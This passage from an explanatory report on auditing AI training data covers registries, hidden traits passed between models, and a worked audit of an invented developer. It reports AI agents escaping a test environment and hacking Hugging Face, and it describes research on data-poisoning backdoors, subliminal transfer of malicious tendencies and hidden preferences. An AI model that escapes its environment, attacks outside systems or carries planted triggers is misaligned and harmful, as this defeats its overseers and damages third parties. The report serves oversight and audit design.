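The student often names the teacher's animal, although no animal appears in its training data. Cloud and colleagues also found that a teacher with malicious tendencies could pass them on through numbers. They reported that the effect through numbers required the teacher and student to start from the same base model.

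Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their tests, it appeared when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small add-ons to a model, but disappeared when they fine-tuned all of the model's parameters. It also depended on the opening instructions. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training and in 12.9% when given none, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning.

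Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute part of this. They trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher and tuned the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, separately for every setting. The student with the smallest LoRA add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% under full fine-tuning, where all parameters can change. But more varied data strengthened the effect, and full fine-tuning could also transmit the preference, given orders of magnitude more of that data. Penalties that keep a model close to its starting point also strengthened the transfer, so a developer who adds them as a precaution could make the problem worse.

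A related effect, phantom transfer, occurs through ordinary answers to ordinary instructions. Researchers give the teacher model a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, and remove every answer that refers to it. The preference still passes to students trained on the remaining answers, even students from other model families. Feng and colleagues report that people and language models can often find subtle traces of the preference in this data, which may explain why it crosses between families. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that simple software that compares the meanings of texts could identify the topic of the hidden preference, which makes this data easier to audit than number sequences.

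A third method lets a developer pass on a hidden preference without generating any text. A model with the preference scores the entries of an existing dataset, and the researchers train a student model on the entries that best fit the preference. The student learns the preference from the selection, even though every entry could come from a lawful, documented and human-written source.

A registry entry that reads "25,800 sequences of three-digit numbers" could therefore pass all four tests and give an overseer no warning. The useful facts are which model generated or selected the data, what instructions that model had, and whether the new model shares its base model. The last fact matters most when a developer trains on its own earlier models' outputs, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5. The EU template does not cover the instructions.

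An overseer who knew which model generated the data could test that model's behaviour directly, if the developer had kept it. Methods for checking the data itself are less developed. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) gave teacher models a trait by adding a fixed direction to their internal calculations. The parameter changes that training on the teachers' data would cause were correlated with that direction. An auditor might use this correlation to screen a dataset for a trait, but she would probably have to know which trait to look for.

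### Training elsewhere, or later

A developer that trains in a country without a disclosure duty mainly escapes enforcement. In an English copyright case, for example, Getty Images dropped its claim about the training of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, during the 2025 trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The High Court then held that the model itself was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs because it did not store them.

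The EU and China avoid this problem for models offered on their own markets, because their duties apply wherever the developer trained the model. But neither gives inspectors access to a foreign data centre. Cloud contracts, staff location records and network logs may show where a run took place, but the developer or its cloud provider holds them. Regulators could require a dated commitment and a copy of the training log before a model goes on sale, so that they can get the evidence when a dispute begins.

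A registry rule that covers only models sold in the regulated market would leave out the rest. A company could train a model abroad on restricted data, use it to write synthetic text and import only the text. The domestic record would list a generator that no domestic authority could examine. Decentralised training weakens the rule further, since a run spread over several countries has no obvious home jurisdiction.

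A developer can defeat binding by training the model on more data after an audit. The record was accurate when the auditor read it, but it no longer covers all the training data. This is detectable in principle, because any further training changes the parameters and therefore their fingerprint. An auditor should attach her findings to the fingerprint of the audited model, so that an official can later compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use.

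Reporting deadlines are a weaker safeguard, even when as short as China's ten working days. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. If so, a list of generators could be out of date within a day.

### Which gaps can close

Registries could close the gaps around vague entries and reused certificates at little cost by requiring checkable fields and fingerprints. They could also catch much of the borrowed proof and relabelling by contacting licensors and requiring a link to each source's own entry. These measures come first because a regulator could require them without new technology or access to anyone's computers.

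A dishonest developer can fill in every registry field correctly for the data it admits to, while omitting other sources, adding data after an audit, rewriting data without disclosing it, or distilling from another model without declaring it. Detecting these evasions requires access to the training run. Auditors can expose them by replaying training steps, checking retained originals and fingerprinting the finished model, though checking only a sample would often miss small additions. Data added after an audit is the easiest evasion to catch, and a small omitted dataset is the hardest.

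Hidden traits, training beyond any regulator's reach and the unknown history of models that generate training data would remain problems even with good records and a verified training run. The third is the most serious, because a developer that trains its public model on the outputs of a secret one can hide almost any of the others. To trace this, an overseer would also need records of the secret model's training run, and might not know that the model existed.

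## An audit worked through with numbers

This example shows how the checks fit together. The company, Fellside, and the language model it has released, Tarn, are invented, but the formulas and research results are real. Tarn has 100 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. Fellside declares 200 sources of training data totalling 8.5 trillion tokens. A regulator sends an auditor who can demand Fellside's records, its data and the finished model. Chinese inspectors come closest to having these powers, while it is unclear whether the EU's AI Office could demand the data.

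### Step 1: Reconcile the quantities

The auditor first checks whether the declared data is enough to account for the computing power that Fellside used. To predict a token, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter, according to *Inference economics of language models* (2025). Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which gives a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

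Fellside rented its chips, and the cloud provider's records show 4.2 million chip-hours. The auditor assumes that the chips averaged 40% of their maximum speed of 10^15 operations a second each, so the run would have used about 6 × 10^24 operations. Dividing by 6 × 100 billion gives 10 trillion tokens, which is 1.5 trillion more than Fellside declared.

She can't accuse Fellside of anything yet, because the estimate depends on several assumptions:

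- **Chip efficiency.** If the chips averaged 34% of their top speed instead of 40%, the run processed 8.5 trillion tokens and there is no gap.
- **Recalculation.** Some developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again. The formula in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) allows for this and works out at about eight operations instead of six. Tarn would then have processed only 7.5 trillion tokens, fewer than Fellside declared.
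- **Long passages.** The same formula rises with the length of the passages that the model trains on. For a model of Tarn's likely shape, passages of 2,048 tokens add about 3% to the operations, and passages of 32,000 tokens add about 50%.
- **Mixture-of-experts models.** The rule needs the number of active parameters, as in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026). If Tarn used only 25 billion of its parameters at a time, the same computation would imply 40 trillion tokens.
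- **Frozen parameters.** Fine-tuning with LoRA takes fewer operations. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) adjusts the rule for this.

A direct count avoids most of these problems. Fellside's training log shows one million steps of 10 million tokens each, or 10 trillion tokens. The log is Fellside's own record, but it agrees with the cloud provider's chip-hours, and the training code does no recalculation, so the gap is real.

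Fellside explains most of the gap. The program went through one trillion tokens of the best material twice. It also repeated 0.2 trillion tokens when it restarted from earlier checkpoints after crashes. Both repeats appear in the log. That leaves 0.3 trillion tokens, more than ten times the size of Books3. Fellside's staff reply that this was synthetic text from an older Fellside model, and that they left it off the list because no outside supplier was involved.

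The auditor can partly check this too. Generating 0.3 trillion tokens with a model of Tarn's size would take about 6 × 10^22 operations, or 1% of the training total. The cloud provider's records show a separate job of about that size, run two months before training began. They don't show what the job produced, but they make the explanation credible. She adds the synthetic text as source 201, which brings the total to 8.8 trillion tokens.

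This check takes little work and reveals large omissions. The model registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would collect each model's parameter count, computing power and token count, so an official could do the same calculation for every registered model. But Fellside's omission was only 3.4%, which is within the proposal's 5% margin for token counts. The check would also miss small fine-tuning sets and swaps, such as 0.3 trillion tokens of pirated books in place of the same amount of declared web text.

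### Step 2: Match the sources to outside documents

The auditor then looks for a document from someone other than Fellside for each source.

| Kind of source | Sources | Tokens (trillions) | Document from outside Fellside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 90 | 3.9 | The publisher's own copy and licence page |
| Fellside's own crawls | 10 | 3.4 | None |
| Bought data, and the seller confirms the sale | 70 | 0.6 | Contract and the seller's reply |
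| Bought data, and the seller doesn't answer | 18 | 0.1 | Contract |
| Bought data with a Chinese registration certificate | 8 | 0.1 | Contract and certificate |
| Users' chats | 4 | 0.4 | None |
| Synthetic text | 1 | 0.3 | None |

Outside documents exist for 186 of the 201 sources, or 93%, but those 186 sources hold only 4.7 trillion of the 8.8 trillion tokens, or 53%. Fellside would prefer to quote the first figure, but the second is more useful because a few large crawls supply much of the text.

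Even 53% is an overestimate, because a public dataset's web page shows only that the dataset exists and what licence someone attached to it, and such licences are often wrong. Only the bought data, 0.8 trillion tokens or 9%, comes with a signed agreement from a seller. Three of the eight datasets with certificates have fingerprints on file, so the auditor can confirm that Fellside's copies of those three are the registered files. For the other five, she can compare only the name, size and description.

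Fellside has its own logs for the crawls and consent records for the chats. The auditor can test the crawl logs by choosing 50 websites and asking their owners whether Fellside's crawler visited on the recorded dates. Some owners will have deleted their server logs, but a few clear contradictions would justify a closer look.

### Step 3: Sample the content

The largest of the ten crawls contains one billion web pages. The auditor draws 100,000 at random for her team to read. If a share p of the pages has some problem, a sample of n pages will include at least one such page with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. This is the same formula as for replayed training steps.

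| Pages with the problem | Expected number in the sample | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,000 | Practically certain |
| 100,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 250 | 0.025 | 2.5% |

Sampling works well for common problems. Fellside states in its record that it removed home addresses from the crawl, but the team finds them on 900 of the sampled pages. From this, the auditor can estimate that between 8.4 and 9.6 million pages in the whole crawl contain a home address, so the record is inaccurate on a point that matters to many people.

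Rare problems can also do harm, and 250 documents can be enough. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 planted documents to the training data to make each model produce gibberish whenever its prompt contained a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

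This is a problem for anyone who relies on sampling, because a larger corpus makes each planted page harder to find, but the attacker doesn't seem to need more of them. However, Souly and colleagues tested nothing as large as Tarn, and the gibberish their attack produced is a mild harm. They also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar attack, and they did not test whether the effects survive post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that effects planted in pretraining can survive clean post-training, and that ordinary capability tests did not reveal them.

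The auditor would have to sample about 12 million pages to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the 250 planted pages. Reading them at a minute a page would take one person more than a century of working days. The reader would also have to recognise a planted page, which might look ordinary.

Software can help if the auditor knows what she is looking for. Suppose a classifier catches all 250 planted pages and wrongly flags one clean page in 10,000. It would flag about 100,000 pages. Reading those would take her team as long as reading the random sample, but all 250 planted pages would be among them. A real classifier would miss some, and would be of little use against a kind of planted text that nobody had seen.

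### Step 4: Check the commitment and the replay log

Before training, Fellside published a top hash that committed it to a specific dataset. During the run, its software logged every step and replayed 1% of them. This software is the most optimistic part of the example, because nobody has tried anything like it on a model as large as Tarn.

The auditor recomputes the top hash from Fellside's files, and it matches. The files include the synthetic text, so Fellside had committed to that text before training and omitted it only from its declaration. All the replayed steps match too. Replaying 1% of the steps would probably have revealed tampering if hundreds of steps had been falsified, but it could easily have missed tampering with a few dozen.

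Fellside has logs for two fine-tuning runs, but the fingerprint of the released model differs from the last one in the second log, so the model must have changed after that run. Fellside's engineers then recall a third, short run on 40,000 sample conversations. They still have a file of conversations but no log, so the auditor can't confirm that the run used this file or that it used no other data. The third run therefore fails the binding test, which pretraining passes as far as the replays can show.

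### Step 5: Probe the model

The auditor now tests Tarn for data that Fellside says it did not use. She runs a membership test on each of 40 collections of text, with a 5% risk of a false alarm per test, and three come up positive. If Fellside had used none of the collections, she would still expect two false alarms, and the chance of three or more would be about 32%. The three positives are therefore no reason for suspicion.

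She repeats the three positive tests with different documents from the same collections. Two are now negative, but a collection of out-of-print novels tests positive again. This could still be a false alarm, particularly if her comparison texts were poorly matched, so she searches the training data. At about four bytes a token, the corpus takes up about 35 terabytes, which a computer reading one gigabyte a second can search in about ten hours. She finds the novels inside one of the 90 public datasets, whose description doesn't mention them. Fellside named the dataset truthfully and may not have known what was in it.

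The probing tells her little about the third fine-tuning run, because a negative result would not clear Fellside.

The auditor had Tarn's parameters, so she could run the model herself. If Fellside had offered only an online service, she would have had to trust that the answers came from the model under audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied a related deception, in which a developer passes off a model's response to one input as its response to another. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and built detectors with different amounts of access, data and computing power. Access to the models' internal calculations helped most, probably because many layers of calculation are harder to fake than a single answer.

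Goyal and colleagues studied a different task, estimating whether a model treats two groups equally, and found that more queries and computing power helped more than access did. A regulator that can't get full access might therefore bargain for more testing in some audits. The study did not vary access to training data, so it doesn't show whether this would work for provenance. More testing probably would not have replaced access here, because searching the data settled a question that the membership tests had left open.

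### Step 6: Write the finding

The auditor should state each conclusion only as strongly as the evidence allows.

| Test | What she can report | What she must leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Fellside omitted 0.3 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and the corrected list matches the logged token count | Small undeclared datasets |
| Accuracy | Some 9 million pages contain home addresses that Fellside said it had removed, and one public dataset contains undescribed novels | Rare harmful content, and whether Fellside had permission for most of the text |
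| Binding | Every replayed pretraining step used the committed data | The third fine-tuning run, and what the older model that wrote the synthetic text was trained on |

Her wording matters most if her sample contained no planted pages. It would be wrong to write that "the data contains no planted pages". She could write that none of 100,000 randomly chosen pages was recognisably planted, and that up to about 30,000 such pages could still be in the crawl at the usual 95% confidence. A regulator can act on that statement, although it is less reassuring.

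*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels that would tell readers how far to trust an audit. At the lowest level, where Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. The levels cover a company's whole approach to safety and security, so they fit a data audit only loosely. Fellside's audit would probably be at the second level, because the auditor saw much private information but still depended on some of Fellside's logs.

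They also recommend that a finding lapse when one of its assumptions stops being true, so the auditor's report should expire if Fellside trains Tarn further. Fellside should get a chance to correct factual errors before publication, but not to change the conclusions.

### Staff, time and access in real reviews

The table gives a rough estimate of the work in Fellside's audit, assuming eight-hour days.

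| Step | Assumed work | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Quantities | Two people for a week | 10 |
| 2. Documents | Two hours for each of 201 sources | 50 |
| 3. Content | One minute for each of 100,000 pages | 208 |
| 4. Commitment and logs | Three people for a week | 15 |
| 5. Probing | Two people for two weeks | 20 |
| 6. Report | Two people for a week | 10 |

The audit takes 313 person-days in total, two thirds of them for reading pages. That is a poor use of people's time, because the sample still has almost no chance of catching 250 planted pages. Reading a sample of 5,000 pages would take about ten person-days and have a 99% chance of catching a problem that affects one page in 1,000. The audit would then need about 115 person-days, and auditors could use some of the time saved for targeted searches.

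Outside reviewers have had much less time than this. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's offices over six days, or at most 18 person-days of work. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents were involved. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

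The closest precedent for searching training data is the newspapers' case against OpenAI. In a joint letter to the court on 1 November 2024, the Times and Daily News Plaintiffs reported that their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days on the inspection and were "nowhere near done". They had already found millions of their articles, despite nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. In the same letter, OpenAI described the data as several hundred terabytes of unstructured text and blamed the disruptions on badly formed searches by the newspapers' consultants. It had also installed hundreds of software tools for the inspection.

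Much of the dispute was about who should search the training data. The newspapers wanted OpenAI to identify which of their works it had used. OpenAI replied that it could not easily do so, and that the newspapers' requests, which covered nearly 20 million works, amounted to almost 500 million questions. In July 2026 the newspapers asked the judge to sanction OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused OpenAI of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data. An OpenAI spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false", according to the Associated Press's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

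An auditor can avoid this argument by asking at the start for a signed list of every tool the developer has for searching its data. She should use those tools and repeat some of the searches with her own software. If the results differ, she has found either a technical fault or a reason to question the developer's staff.

### Keeping the data confidential

Developers have good reasons to worry about leaks, because an auditor sees which sources a company chose, how it filtered them, and users' private chats. According to Futurism, outsiders first saw OpenAI's training data in a secured room that the company set up in San Francisco for the authors' inspectors. Press Gazette reports that representatives of the Authors Guild and the news site Raw Story have since inspected the data for their own cases.

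Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could summarise material that is too sensitive for any auditor to see, though the auditor would have to trust the summary. The company's board and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, and the public would get a shorter or redacted version. In Fellside's audit, most of the team could work with counts and search results, and only the people reading sampled pages and chats would need to see the text.

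Confidentiality rules can also protect a company from embarrassment. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, citing trade secrets. In the Hugging Face review, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators added a statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise.

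A statement like that is a useful safeguard, and a regulator could require one in every audit report. The contract could also list in advance what the company may remove. Fellside would have a fair case for removing its filter settings and the names of its smaller suppliers, but not the finding that 9 million pages contain home addresses, because a competitor couldn't use that number.
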